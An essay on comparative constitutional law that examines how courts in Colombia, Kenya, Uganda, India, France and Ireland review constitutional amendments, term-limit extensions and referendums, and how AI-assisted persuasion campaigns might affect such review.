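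A defining element of the existing constitution is that voters choose the head of state for a fixed term. An amendment creating a monarchy would give that office to one family for life. The two are incompatible, so the amendment would replace the constitution.

Most of the refinements in C-1040 concern the first step. Judges must say exactly what the element is, derive it from several provisions, and show why it defines the constitution as a whole. They must also find that the amendment replaced this element, not merely that it modified or contradicted it. On paper, this test allows more amendments than Germany's Article 79(3), which forbids amendments that "affect" the protected principles.

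The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-970/04* (2004) describes this review as a judgment on the competence of the amending body rather than on the content of the amendment. That is difficult to accept, since nobody can tell whether Congress has replaced the separation of powers without reading what the amendment does to them. The description was useful to the court mainly because it brought the review within Article 241.

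### One re-election in 2005

Uribe won the presidency in 2002 as an outsider and became popular for his perceived successes against guerrilla groups. The constitution allowed him one term. In December 2004 Congress passed an amendment that let a sitting president run once more, and a transitional clause confirmed that it applied to Uribe.

At least one legislator's vote was corrupt. El Venezolano Houston's *El Congreso colombiano eliminó la reelección presidencial* reports that Yidis Medina, who had voted for the re-election amendment in Congress, said in 2008 that officials in Uribe's government had bought her vote, and that the Supreme Court sentenced her. By then Uribe was halfway through the second term the amendment allowed him.

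The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-1042/05* (2005), in a companion case, records both sides' arguments. Eusebio Clavijo Sánchez, the citizen who sued, pointed out that no candidate had proposed re-election in the 2002 campaign, so voters had never authorised it. The interior minister replied that the court had no authority to examine the amendment's content, and added that the president gained no new powers, that a time limit still existed, and that voters had one more candidate to choose from.

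In C-1040 the court upheld re-election, finding that a second consecutive term did not replace the separation of powers, checks and balances, equality or the rule of law. But according to the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-1057/05* (2005), re-election was valid only if the president and rival candidates were treated equally.

The judges struck down only a transitional rule about the law meant to guarantee this equality. Under that rule, the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, would write the law if Congress did not pass one in time or if the Constitutional Court annulled it. The Constitutional Court held that this would replace the separation of powers, because lawmaking belongs to the legislature. It therefore treated one temporary law written by judges as a replacement, although it had accepted four more years for the president as an amendment. The finding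 of replacement seems stricter than the court's own test, under which an exception to a principle should count as a modification.

### No third term in 2010

Uribe's supporters then collected signatures for a referendum on a third term. Under the text Congress finally approved, anyone elected president for two terms "may be elected only for one more" (in translation). Colombian law requires the Constitutional Court to review every statute that calls a constitutional referendum before the vote takes place. On 26 February 2010, the court struck this statute down by seven votes to two (Begg 2010, *Re-election referendum entirely unconstitutional*).

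The Corte Constitucional's *Comunicado No. 9* (2010) sets out a long series of procedural faults:

- The committee promoting the referendum used a separate association, which it controlled, to raise and manage its money.
- The committee spent more than six times the permitted total, and some individual contributions were almost thirty times the legal maximum.
- Congress began work on the bill without the official certificate that the campaign had obeyed the financing rules.
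- The citizens' petition, which had the support of 14.59% of the electoral roll, would have let a president return only after sitting out a term. A Senate committee changed this to immediate re-election halfway through the process, so the new text went through two of the four required debates.
- The lower house met in special session at five past midnight, some eighteen hours before the official gazette published the decree that called the session.
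- Five representatives broke a binding decision of their own party, which made their votes invalid.

These faults made the judgment easier to defend, because a judge who rejected the idea of substitution could still have annulled the law on the ground that the campaign had broken the financing rules. One of the two dissenters was Mauricio González, the court's president, who had intervened as a private citizen in 2005 to ask the court not to review the content of amendments.

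The court also held that a third term would replace parts of the constitution. Landau (2015), in *Term Limits Manipulation across Latin America*, explains that the court's reasoning centred on appointments. Over three consecutive terms, a president could dominate the prosecutors, the ombudsman, the central bank and the judiciary, which were meant to be independent under the constitution. The court noted that many countries allow two terms and far fewer allow three.

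The nine judges of Colombia's Constitutional Court serve eight years and cannot serve again. Congress elects each judge from a list of three names, and the president draws up the lists for three of the nine seats. If vacancies were spread evenly, a president would draw up one or two lists in four years, three in eight years, and four or five in twelve. After the eighth year, the president would be naming candidates to replace judges chosen from that same president's earlier lists. A president whose allies control Congress also has influence over the other six seats, because Congress makes the final choice.

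The court listed the separation of powers, checks and balances, alternation in office, equality, and the principle that laws must be general. The last principle fits the case well, because Uribe was the only living person the new text would have helped. A year earlier, in a case about civil servants, the court had begun asking whether an amendment favours a particular person. Outsiders can verify this more easily than a legislature's motives, and the test would catch many amendments that leaders write for themselves.

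Benítez (2026), in *A Response to Luis Guillermo Guerrero*, thinks the two judgments are inconsistent. In 2005 challengers warned the court what a second term would do to appointments, but the judges largely confined themselves to the text of the amendment. In 2010 they relied on the damage the second term had done. A partial defence of the court is that it had only predictions in 2005 but had evidence by 2010. But a court that waits for evidence gives the president several years to appoint officials, including some of the people who will decide the next case.

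### Popularity, compliance and campaign money

Landau describes Uribe as extremely popular and reports that his supporters were confident of winning the referendum. The rules favoured them, because a Colombian referendum needs only a majority of the votes cast and a turnout above a quarter of the electoral roll. If everyone who signed the petition had voted Yes and turnout had barely passed a quarter, Yes would have won with about 58%. The opposition's best tactic might have been to abstain in order to keep turnout below the threshold.

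Uribe nevertheless accepted the ruling and left office in 2010. Landau attributes this partly to Uribe's dependence on a loose coalition. He had no disciplined party, so he had little choice once important allies accepted the judgment. The appointment process for the Constitutional Court also helped, because three different institutions draw up the lists of candidates and even a strong president had trouble packing the court. Congress later abolished re-election at the urging of Uribe's successor, Juan Manuel Santos.

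The timing also mattered, because the court ruled before the vote and so stopped a popular proposal without having to overturn a result. The result would have made no legal difference. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-180/07* (2007) explains that citizens who vote on an amendment act as one of the constituted powers and remain subordinate to the constitution. But annulling a vote that millions of people had just cast would probably have been much harder politically.

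Uribe's promoters exceeded the spending limits because gathering support took a great deal of money. A campaign that used AI to persuade people could cost much less and might stay within the same limits. But the court's stated principle was broader than money. It objected that disproportionate resources had favoured one side, contrary to political pluralism. Judges could apply that reasoning to a government with exclusive access to voters' phone numbers or to the country's main messaging service. This is an inference, because the 2010 case did not involve AI.

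### How much the test restrains the judges

By Ramírez Cleves's count, the court has used the substitution doctrine ten times to annul all or part of an amendment. Only the 2010 judgment kept a president from another term. Others concerned civil servants, the election of mayors, and life imprisonment for people who rape or murder children. The court has treated public morality and appointment by merit as among the defining elements of the constitution.

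The syllogism gives judges clear steps to follow, but the outcome depends almost entirely on how they describe the element in the first step. In the civil service cases, for example, Congress amended the constitution in 2008 so that temporary officials could become permanent without a competitive examination. The court annulled the change, and later annulled a compromise that gave these officials points for experience. The compromise survives if the defining element is "appointment by merit", since experience might reasonably count as merit, but fails if the element is "appointment by competitive examination". Benítez argues that the court chose the second description without leaving room for disagreement, and makes a similar complaint about later rulings that protected the judges' own institutions.

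Ramírez Cleves also reports the legal scholar Bernal Pulido's criticism that the court alone decides both what the essential elements are and when an amendment replaces one. No method can remove this problem entirely, but requiring the court to write down its steps at least lets readers find where they disagree, as in the case of the examinations.

### Kenya's four steps

Kenya's 2010 constitution has two levels of protection. Parliament can amend most provisions by a two-thirds vote in each house. Amendments on ten subjects, including the president's term, the independence of the judiciary and the functions of Parliament, also require a referendum. Under Article 257, citizens can start the amendment process by "popular initiative", which requires a million signatures and the approval of a majority of the 47 county assemblies. The bill then needs only an ordinary majority of the members in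 each house.

The Building Bridges Initiative (BBI) took this second route. It began with a public handshake in March 2018 between President Uhuru Kenyatta and Raila Odinga, his main opponent in the previous year's disputed election. Kenyatta appointed a taskforce and then a steering committee, whose report became a bill with 74 amendments. The bill added 70 parliamentary constituencies and allocated them to particular counties, a job the constitution gives to the electoral commission. Supporters collected the signatures, and opponents filed eight petitions in court.

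In May 2021 the High Court of Kenya declared the bill unconstitutional in *Ndii & others v Attorney General & others* (2021). The five judges relied heavily on history. Kenya's independence constitution of 1963 had divided power, but politicians amended it so often that by the end of 1980 the country was in effect authoritarian, and it later became a one-party state by law. The judges concluded that Kenyans had wanted to prevent this from happening again when they made a new constitution in 2010, after years of public debate. The judges distinguished three kinds of power.

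| Power | How it is exercised | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Primary constituent power | Civic education, public participation, a constituent assembly and a referendum | Everything, including the basic structure |
| Secondary constituent power | Public participation, Parliament and a referendum | Matters outside the basic structure |
| Constituted power | Parliament alone | Lesser matters that need no referendum |

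Only the first power can alter the basic structure, and using it takes four steps in order. The state first educates citizens about the constitution so that they can take part meaningfully. Officials then collect citizens' proposals. Next, representatives elected for this purpose debate a draft. Finally, voters accept or reject it in a referendum.

This rule is less strict than India's, because it allows fundamental changes through a more demanding procedure instead of forbidding them. But the Kenyan constitution does not mention the four steps or a constituent assembly, so a government that wanted to comply would have had to invent the rules for electing one. The High Court was also vague about when the steps applied. It said the basic structure was in the preamble, all eighteen chapters and the six schedules, but that not every clause in them was protected, and it declined to list the ones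 that were.

The Court of Appeal upheld the judgment in August 2021 and, according to JURIST's *Kenya appellate court affirms high court judgment invalidating constitutional amendment bill* (2021), endorsed the same four steps. Support among its seven judges fell as the claims became more specific. *BBI Appeal* (2021), an analysis in the Kenyan magazine The Elephant, reports that they voted six to one that the basic-structure doctrine applied in Kenya, five to two that it limited the amendment procedure, and four to three in favor of the four steps.

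### Why the Supreme Court disagreed

On 31 March 2022 the Supreme Court rejected both the doctrine and the four steps by six votes to one, with Justice Ibrahim dissenting, as The Elephant's *The Kenyan Supreme Court's BBI Judgment Part I* (2022) reports. Justice Njoki Ndung'u thought it unnecessary to import the doctrine into Kenya, according to The Standard's summary of her opinion, *Justice Njoki Ndung'u BBI judgement in her own words*.

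The main reason is that Kenya's constitution has two levels of protection. India's Parliament can amend most of the constitution by itself, so judges there added a limit that the text lacked. Kenya's constitution already lists its most important subjects and requires a referendum to change them. If judges added a further procedure, they would override the drafters' deliberate choice. This is a good answer to the claim that Kenya needs the doctrine to fill a gap. It is weaker when a leader can win the referendum, because the leader then controls the vote that the drafters relied on as a safeguard.

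Several of the judges seem to have noticed this difficulty. I-CONnect's *Basic Structure and Tiered Amendment Processes* finds that at least four of the seven accepted a difference between "amendment" and "repeal" and would review a bill that amounted to repeal. They disagreed on what that review would involve. The Supreme Court therefore rejected the doctrine's name and the procedure the lower courts had attached to it, but most of its judges kept the distinction on which Colombia's test depends.

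### A president behind a popular initiative

The bill failed anyway, because the Supreme Court agreed with the courts below that a president may not use the popular initiative. Ombati lists this among the court's holdings in the *Nairobi Law Monthly*. The court also found the part of the bill on the new constituencies invalid because the public had not had a proper chance to comment on it.

The High Court had given the fullest reasons. It reasoned that the popular initiative exists for private citizens who have no other way to propose an amendment, whereas a president can propose one through a bill that the attorney general brings to Parliament. The president also has duties later in the process, including asking the electoral commission to hold the referendum, and nobody should be "both a player and the umpire in the same match".

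Kenyatta's lawyers could point out that the bill's formal promoters were two other people, one of them the member of parliament Junet Mohamed. The Elephant's *The Law Is Clear* (2021) describes the dispute over who was really behind the bill, these promoters or the president. The High Court concluded that it was Kenyatta, because he had created the steering committee through a notice in the government's official gazette and the committee had reported to him as president. Ndung'u disagreed, holding that a president may start an initiative like any other citizen and that the formal promoters had in fact started this one.

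Colombia's judges had done something similar when they treated the fundraising association and the referendum committee as one organisation. In both countries the leader's side had left documents, but a more careful president could let a private group make the proposal and help it informally, and a judge might find no proof of who began it.

AI could help such a group collect signatures. At the rates in the British petition experiments, a million additional signatures would take about 5 to 8 million conversations, in a country with roughly 22 million registered voters. That would be a large campaign, and the BBI's promoters passed a million signatures without one, so the number of signatures required probably does not stop a Kenyan president.

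The ruling closes one route to amendment but does not restrict what amendments can contain, so a president with the support of two-thirds of both houses could introduce the same bill through Parliament. *The Hydra and the Sword* (2025) describes this as the Kenyan courts' general approach, in which they make sure that each abusive amendment goes through deep public participation but do not veto it. The 2022 case did not test whether a president would defy such a ruling to stay in power, because Kenyatta was about to reach the two-term limit and William Ruto, who had opposed the BBI, won the election that August.

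### Uganda's age limit

Ugandan judges accepted the basic-structure doctrine, which Kenya's Supreme Court rejected, but still upheld the amendment that President Yoweri Museveni needed to run in 2021. Museveni had governed since 1986. Parliament had abolished presidential term limits in 2005, but candidates still had to be under 75. Museveni would have been too old by 2021, and Parliament removed the age limit in December 2017.

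The Constitutional Court upheld the removal of the age limit by four votes to one in 2018, and the Supreme Court agreed by four to three the following year. The majority did not regard a candidate's age as part of the basic structure. Taken alone, that is reasonable, since many democracies have no upper age limit and voters can reject a candidate they think too old. But the age rule was the last legal barrier to Museveni's staying in office, and judges who consider only the clause in front of them will miss this, much as Colombia's court did in 2005. Museveni ran in 2021 and won. The Constitutional Court did annul a provision by which members of Parliament had extended their own term from five years to seven.

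### The test amendment in Colombia and Kenya

In Colombia, the sentence that lets the president make, change and repeal laws by decree should fail, because the court has already named the separation of powers as a defining element of the constitution. The amendment would replace that separation with an incompatible arrangement in which one person can undo anything the legislature does. It would also be hard for the court to justify approving a general lawmaking power for the president after it refused to let the Council of State write a single temporary law.

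The court might uphold a smaller decree power. Benítez describes three judgments from 2003 and 2004 in which it upheld rules that let the president legislate by decree on certain matters reserved for Congress if Congress missed a short deadline. Judges could review the decrees only after they took effect. A leader could start with powers like these and set deadlines that a divided Congress was sure to miss.

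The sentence on judges should also fail, because the court counts the autonomy of the judiciary among the defining elements and Colombia deliberately divides the nomination of its constitutional judges among three institutions. If a leader sought a referendum, the court would review it before the vote. If Congress passed the amendment by itself, any citizen could challenge it, but only within a year of its publication.

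The Kenyan result is less certain. The High Court and the Court of Appeal would have annulled the amendment even after a Yes vote, because no constituent assembly had debated it. The Supreme Court's judgment requires a referendum, which the leader in the imaginary case has won. If the leader's allies introduced the bill in Parliament, the ban on presidential initiatives would not apply. Challengers could argue that rule by decree repeals the constitution. At least four of the judges who sat in 2022 would have been open to that argument, but nobody knows what remedy they would have given.

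The challengers would also argue that the public had not taken part properly, and AI could make that claim harder to judge. A government chatbot that discussed the amendment with millions of citizens, in every local language and at any hour, could mislead them while appearing to provide excellent civic education. The British persuasion experiments found that the most persuasive chatbots can also make many false claims. To tell education from manipulation, a court would need the power to make the government hand over the instructions it gave the chatbot and a sample of the conversations.

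## Limiting judicial review to the core of electoral democracy

In Germany, India and Colombia, a court can annul an amendment that a large elected majority has passed, and the legislature cannot lawfully overrule the court. Critics object that this lets long-dead framers or unelected judges defeat the citizens who have to live under the constitution.

1. Citizens are political equals, so they should settle disagreements about their common rules by voting.
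2. The authors of a constitution could make mistakes, and their authority over later generations fades.
3. An unamendable rule leaves today's citizens no lawful way to correct a mistake, however many of them want to.
4. Where the text contains no such rule, judges decide what is unamendable, and no elected body can reverse them.
5. Unamendability therefore gives founders or judges a power over living citizens that nobody should have in a democracy.

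The claim about fading authority comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Çapar quotes him as denying that any human institution can make laws that last forever. Çapar also cites Leslie Green's warning against institutions that work like ratchets and make inevitable errors permanent.

Roznai's delegation theory challenges the third step because it holds that the people keep the power to write a new constitution and so can still correct the old one. Colombia's court similarly defends its doctrine as a way of sending the most important changes to a constituent assembly. Landau replies that this assumes a neat division between amendments, which powerful politicians can abuse, and new constitutions, which express what the people really want. But powerful politicians can also write new constitutions, as leaders in Hungary and Venezuela did. A second problem with the delegation reply is that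 the limit on amendments protects very little if replacing the constitution is easy, and citizens are still stuck with the founders' mistakes if replacing it is nearly impossible.

A better reply starts from the equality of citizens. A majority that abolishes competitive elections takes away the minority's chance of becoming a majority. Green's warning also applies here, because voters cannot use elections to undo an amendment that ended them. But this reply justifies protecting only elections and whatever they need to work. It gives no reason to forbid a monarchy or to guarantee competitive examinations for civil servants. It also leaves judges to decide what elections need.

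### Dixon and Landau's limited doctrine

*Transnational Constitutionalism and a Limited Doctrine of Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendment* (2015), by Dixon and Landau, proposes a test that stays close to this justification. According to Hoi Kong's 2016 review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, they wanted to solve the problem that a court with the power to stop an attack on democracy can also annul an amendment merely because it prefers its own reading of the constitution, even when reasonable people disagree about that reading.

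One solution would be to give judges a short, closed list of protected provisions. Dixon and Landau reject it because a government could leave every item on the list alone and still damage democracy through a combination of other changes. Another would be to let judges annul any amendment that might harm democracy. That would cover the combinations, but almost any reform of courts or elections might do some harm, so judges could still annul almost any of them.

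Dixon and Landau call their standard "broad but weak". It is broad because judges may consider any kind of amendment, and weak because they may annul one only if it threatens a substantial adverse impact on core democratic values. A court first identifies the principle or institution at risk, then decides whether the amendment, alone or with other changes, would damage it substantially. Their later book defines those core values more precisely as the democratic minimum core.

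At both stages, the judges compare their view with the law and practice of other democracies. If many healthy democracies do without an institution, it is probably not essential. The comparison is meant to make judges reconsider their view, but it doesn't bind them. Dixon and Landau give the example of Germany's power to ban political parties. A German judge might find no consensus among democracies about such bans and still consider them fundamental in Germany, if the judge can give compelling reasons.

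Suppose a government passes three amendments over six years. The first lengthens the president's term from five years to seven, the second puts a ministry in charge of elections, and the third lets the president fill every vacancy on the constitutional court. France had seven-year presidential terms until 2002, ministries help run elections in several established democracies, and Canada's government chooses its Supreme Court judges. A court that compared each amendment separately with the rules in other democracies might uphold all three. Under Dixon and Landau's test, the court would ask whether any healthy democracy gives one president all of these advantages together, and it could annul the third amendment because of its combined effect with the first two.

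This is better than reading each amendment alone, but the earlier changes would probably stay in force, especially where challenges face a time limit, as in Colombia. A leader who understood the test would therefore pass the most valuable change first, while it still looked harmless. A court could reduce this advantage by stating, when it upholds an early change, which later changes would make the combination unacceptable.

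### The appointments commission in India

In October 2015, India's Supreme Court provided a good example of the overreach that Dixon and Landau feared. Since 1993, a few of the court's most senior judges, known as the collegium, had played the decisive role in choosing new judges. In 2014, Parliament passed the 99th Amendment, which transferred this role to a National Judicial Appointments Commission. *Collaboration, Not Confrontation* (Chandrachud 2015) describes the commission's six members: the chief justice, the two next most senior judges, the law minister, and two "eminent persons". The chief justice, the prime minister and the leader of the opposition would nominate the eminent persons for a single three-year term.

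Parliament had approved the amendment almost unanimously, and most of the states had ratified it. The court heard arguments for 31 days and struck the amendment down four to one. According to SCC Online's *NJAC Act and Constitution (Ninety-ninth Amendment) Act declared unconstitutional* (2015), the order also brought back the collegium.

Few people dispute that judicial independence is part of the basic structure, but the majority added that independence requires judges to have primacy in choosing other judges. Chandrachud considers this a serious error, and agrees with the dissenting judge that Parliament should be able to choose among ways of protecting independence. The court also didn't try to interpret the law in a way that would save it, as it usually does. For example, it could have read the law as giving a veto only to the judges on the commission.

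Abeyratne (2015), in *Judicial Supremacy, not Independence, Upheld in NJAC Judgment*, makes much the same comparison that Dixon and Landau recommend. The US president appoints federal judges with the Senate's consent, and Canadian judges are appointed on the government's advice. South Africa's president makes the final choice after a commission recommends candidates, and in Britain a cabinet minister must approve the commission's candidate. Politicians have a large say in appointments in all four countries without any obvious loss of judicial independence.

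The commission's voting rule also counts against the majority's ruling. Any two members could block a candidate for the Supreme Court, so the law minister and one eminent person could have stopped somebody whom all three judges wanted. Chandrachud thinks this worry had some justification. But the same rule prevented the government from appointing anyone unless at least two of the three judges accepted the candidate, so it could have held up appointments but not packed the court. Because the rule was in an ordinary statute, Parliament could later have changed it by a simple majority, but the court could have annulled such a change when it came.

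Indian judges had a local reason for suspicion, since in 1973 and 1977 the government had passed over senior judges who had ruled against it. Dixon and Landau's test would let them rely on that history. However, the history supports a rule that politicians must not choose judges by themselves, which the commission already followed.

### Judicial self-government in Colombia

The Colombian case, decided on 1 June 2016, concerned a 2015 "balance of powers" amendment in which Congress replaced the body that managed the courts. Corte Constitucional de Colombia's *Comunicado No. 23* (2016) reproduces the rules for the new nine-member council. The presidents of the three highest courts had seats, judges elected one member, court employees elected another, and the council chose the other four itself. Neither Colombia's president nor Congress chose any members, although a statute could let ministers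 take part in meetings on particular subjects.

In *Sentencia C-285/16* (2016), the Corte Constitucional de Colombia nevertheless held that the scheme partially replaced the constitution. The court accepted that Congress could abolish even the bodies that the 1991 constitution had created to run the judiciary, but held that it could not remove the principle of judicial self-government. The constitution's text does not mention this principle, which the court derived from the separation of powers and judicial independence.

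The ruling restored the old arrangement, in which the three highest courts choose all six members of the administrative council. Judges ran the judiciary under both systems, and the amendment would mainly have made the highest courts share that power with lower judges and staff. This seems unlikely to have threatened anybody's chance of winning an election, so the amendment should have passed the minimum-core test.

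### How courts acquire the power

Both rulings protected the power of senior judges, as one would expect if courts try to enlarge their own authority. *Judicial self-empowerment and unconstitutional constitutional amendments* (Tommasini 2024), a study of India, Malaysia and Colombia's old Supreme Court, estimates that about two-thirds of the courts that can review amendments gave themselves this power. Many of the others have stretched what their constitutions allow.

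Tommasini argues that courts succeed by making retaliation harmful to the government or pointless, and describes three tactics. The first is to time the ruling well. In 1978 Colombia's Supreme Court struck down an amendment that called an assembly to consider, among other things, creating a separate constitutional court and a disciplinary system for the existing judges. President López was about to leave office, the race to succeed him was close, and the government obeyed. A court can also claim the power to review amendments while letting the government win, as India's did in 1967 when it left existing amendments in force. The third tactic is to choose a case that draws little interest, as Malaysia's Federal Court did in 2017 when it asserted a basic-structure doctrine in a dispute about compensation for land.

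This evidence about motives is circumstantial. Judges may rule near an election because the case is ready, and Tommasini accepts that legal culture and foreign precedents matter too. But the pattern creates a practical difficulty for the limited doctrine, because courts have built their authority partly in minor cases and the minimum-core test requires them to leave minor amendments alone. They could still announce the test while upholding an amendment, to establish the power before they need it. That would follow the Indian tactic of 1967 without blocking ordinary reform.

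### Too vague, too narrow or too late

Tushnet tried to list constitutional changes that would be incompatible with democracy everywhere and found only three: a permanent suspension of elections, perhaps with one party making all policy; complete official discretion to punish any expression; and total surveillance of people in public and private. In Tushnet's view, no recent reform proposal came close to these. It is often hard to know whether less extreme changes will weaken democracy in the long run.

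Tushnet was reviewing Dixon and Landau's later book, which relied on leaders' intentions, but his criticism is also a problem for the 2015 test. If the core covers only the three extremes, courts will almost never use the doctrine. If it covers more, judges must make contestable predictions about politics, which a narrow test was meant to avoid.

Presidential term limits are a good example. Tushnet accepts the widespread view that two terms are enough, largely for the reason Colombia's court gave in 2010. But a president with an ambitious programme might want more time for sincere reasons, especially if the likely successor would abandon it, as Correa's successor did in Ecuador. Prime ministers usually face no term limit. Tushnet therefore doubts that abolishing the limit alone shows that a leader is an aspiring autocrat.

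The imaginary amendment on decrees and judges suggests a partial answer. It is not on Tushnet's list because it leaves elections in place, but the president could use it to rewrite the election law by decree the week before a vote, and judges the president had appointed would hear any complaint. A court can identify that danger from the powers themselves, without guessing at motives. Cases such as a third presidential term remain difficult. Comparison with other countries helps only somewhat, because judges still choose which countries to compare.

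The opposite worry is that a court using a narrow test will act too late. Landau warned in 2013 that when a democracy is in danger, its courts often are too, so the doctrine may fail just when a country needs it. Waiting for a substantial threat increases this risk because leaders usually target the judiciary early. Tommasini likewise notes that if a court delays too long, the government it has to confront may have grown stronger.

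Courts could respond by asking whether an amendment lets the current government, acting alone, choose or remove the judges who review it. This rule would be better than reviewing all changes to courts' membership and powers more strictly than other amendments, because the Indian and Colombian rulings show that judges are most tempted to overreach on such amendments. India's commission and Colombia's council would both pass. Hungary's four extra seats would fail, because the governing alliance had enough votes to fill them alone. The rule is an inference from the cases and would miss slower methods of capturing a court, but it would let a court act before it lost its independence.

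### Votes won with AI

Courts usually have democratic reasons to respect a large majority. If a leader used AI to win that majority, judges might think they owe it less respect. They will find little help in the legal literature, since Landau concedes that nobody can reliably tell a genuine expression of the people's will from a manipulated one. The argument below is therefore an inference from the doctrine and the persuasion experiments.

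Whether voters were manipulated hardly matters when an amendment clearly attacks the core of electoral democracy. The self-preservation argument does not depend on how many people voted to end competitive elections, or why. An amendment that lets the president rule by decree should fail even if 90% of voters approve it in an honest referendum. If a court struck it down because voters were manipulated, the ruling would imply that the amendment could have been valid after a cleaner campaign.

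The size and quality of the vote could matter in closer cases, where judges are unsure whether the damage would be substantial. Roznai proposes reviewing amendments more gently after a demanding, participatory procedure, which would give a successful referendum some weight in these cases. Judges would have good reason to withdraw that deference if there were proof that the government had deceived voters or shut the opposition out of the main messaging service. Persuasion by chatbots would not be reason enough, because campaigns have always tried to persuade, and a judge who discounted those votes would be claiming to know what the voters really thought.

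A court also could not reliably calculate how many votes AI had moved. In the earlier illustrations, a referendum campaign shifted the vote by 2 points at most. A shift of that size could decide a vote of 50.5% to 49.5%, but not one won with 62%. Even in the close vote, judges would have to guess the result without the campaign.

Evidence about AI is more useful for predicting an amendment's effects. If the government controls the channel through which most voters get political information, the opposition already has a smaller chance of winning, so a longer presidential term or a weaker electoral commission would do more damage than in a country with open media. Under Dixon and Landau's test, judges could count this control as part of the combined threat. They could establish who controls the channel without measuring whether it changed anyone's mind.

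A general rule that courts should defer less when AI was used would also be open to abuse. Opposition parties will use AI too, and a court loyal to the government could cite that use to annul an amendment that restored judicial independence. Requiring proof of a substantial threat to elections would make this harder, though a dishonest court could misuse any test.

### The four tests compared

The minimum-core test differs most from the others on the sentence about appointing judges. That sentence might survive on its own, because governments choose judges in some healthy democracies, but it becomes a substantial threat once the same president can also make law by decree. The table shows the likely result of each test before an independent court and includes a milder decree power for comparison.

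| Test | President makes and repeals any law by decree | President appoints every judge | Emergency decrees that expire after six months and that the legislature can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| German unamendable clause | Void: abandons the separation of powers | Uncertain: the court might uphold it or read it narrowly | Might survive as a modification for good reasons |
| Indian basic structure | Very probably void: destroys the balance among the branches | Probably void: ends judicial primacy in appointments | Probably survives: the president can already issue temporary ordinances |
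| Colombian substitution | Void: replaces the separation of powers with its opposite | Probably void: replaces judicial autonomy | Might survive: the court has upheld limited decree powers |
| Democratic minimum core | Void: the president could rewrite the election rules alone | Might survive alone, but void in combination with rule by decree | Survives if the decrees cannot change election law or postpone a vote |

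## Referendums and constituent assemblies as ways around the limits

A leader who expects a court to annul an amendment can try to avoid the amendment rules by appealing directly to voters, who can approve the change in a referendum or elect a constituent assembly to write a new constitution. The leader can then claim that the people made the old constitution and that no clause or judge can bind them.

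### Whether the voters are "the people"

The claim has four steps.

1. The people hold the original constituent power, and they used it to make the constitution.
2. Whoever makes a constitution may replace it at any time and in any way.
3. The voters in a referendum are the people.
4. The result of a referendum is therefore valid even if the vote broke the constitution's own rules.

The third step is the doubtful one, because millions of people can decide something together only if rules settle who may vote, what the question is and how many votes are needed to win. If the constitution supplies those rules, the voters are acting under it, as Colombia's court holds. Otherwise somebody else has to write them, usually the leader who wants the vote.

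Writing the referendum question gives a leader a lot of power. If the typical voter wants presidential power at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the present constitution sets it at 20, the leader can propose 75 and still get that voter's support. The voter chooses Yes because 75 is 25 points too high, while 20 is 30 points too low. Most voters would have preferred 50 to the leader's proposal, but the referendum didn't include that option.

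A leader who loses a referendum can also hold another. In 2007 Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, proposed abolishing presidential term limits as part of a large package of socialist reforms, and narrowly lost the vote. Landau describes how Chávez returned in 2009 with a proposal on term limits alone, extended it to governors, mayors and legislators, and won with 54%. AI could speed up the search for a winning proposal by trying out many packages on voters before the leader picks one, though the persuasion experiments did not test that use.

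Low turnout can also let a minority of the electorate change a constitution. In Croatia's 2013 referendum, about 66% of those who voted chose to define marriage as the union of a man and a woman, but only 38% of the electorate took part, so about a quarter of the electorate approved the change. Rousseau, in *L’équivoque référendaire*, uses the Croatian vote to question whether a referendum is always the most democratic way to decide. Parliament settled the question of same-sex marriage in France, and a judicial council settled it in Brazil.

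A defender of referendums can reply that most constitutions were adopted no more democratically. State parliaments, not voters, approved Germany's Basic Law in 1949, and India's constituent assembly was chosen by provincial legislatures for which only a minority of adults could vote. If those documents can bind later generations, it seems odd that a referendum with universal suffrage cannot undo them. This is a good reply to the view that some clauses are unamendable because the founders had superior authority. It has less force against the argument from equality, which justifies protecting competitive elections regardless of who wrote the rule.

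### French and Irish judges decline to review the result

Until 1962 an electoral college of about 80,000 officeholders chose France's president. Charles de Gaulle wanted voters to choose the president directly. Article 89 of the constitution, the ordinary amendment procedure, required both houses of parliament to pass the bill first, and both were hostile to the change. De Gaulle instead used Article 11, which lets the president put bills on the organisation of public authorities directly to a referendum.

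The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, objected before the vote, but only in private. An extract in the *Revue de droit bilingue* (2022) reports that the Council voted seven to two, with one abstention, to approve a note opposing the procedure. De Gaulle went ahead, threatened to resign if support was weak, and won with 62% of the vote on 28 October.

Gaston Monnerville, the president of the Senate, then asked the Council to review the new law. On 6 November it held by six votes to four that it had no jurisdiction, and Monnerville said the Council had committed suicide. Nine of the ten members who had voted on the private note took part, so at least two who had opposed the procedure before the referendum must have declined to review it afterwards.

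The Conseil constitutionnel reasoned that its power to review "laws" covered only those passed by parliament, not those the people adopt in a referendum, which are the "direct expression of national sovereignty" (in translation). It also noted that the constitution provides for no step between the people's approval of a bill and the president's signature. The Council held only that it could not rule on de Gaulle's procedure, not that the procedure was lawful. The decision is in some tension with Article 3 of the same constitution, which bars any individual or section of the people from claiming the exercise of sovereignty (Legislationline, *Constitution of the French Republic*, 1958). A president who chooses the procedure, the question and the date comes close to doing that.

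The Council again declined to review a law passed by referendum in 1992, as the Revue Politique et Parlementaire notes, and applied the same rule to ordinary and constitutional laws. But since 2000 it has accepted some challenges to the decrees that call a referendum. A future president who copied de Gaulle might face a ruling before the vote, when judges would not be overruling a popular majority.

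Irish judges reach a similar result by following the constitution's text, without needing a theory of popular sovereignty. Article 46 allows any provision to be amended "by way of variation, addition, or repeal", and every amendment must pass both houses of parliament and then a referendum. In 1995 the Supreme Court rejected an argument that natural law overrode an amendment permitting information about abortion services abroad. In a later case it said that a properly approved amendment could not be unconstitutional. The imaginary amendment on decrees and judges would therefore be valid in Ireland after a Yes vote, however much damage it did.

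Irish courts review how referendum campaigns are conducted. A week before the divorce referendum of November 1995, the Supreme Court held in the *McKenna* case that the government's spending of public money to promote a Yes vote was unconstitutional. The amendment passed by 9,114 votes out of more than 1.6 million. A former senator, Des Hanafin, asked the courts to annul the result, but they refused because there was no proof that the spending had materially affected the outcome. Opinion polls had shown support for divorce falling while the government's advertisements ran.

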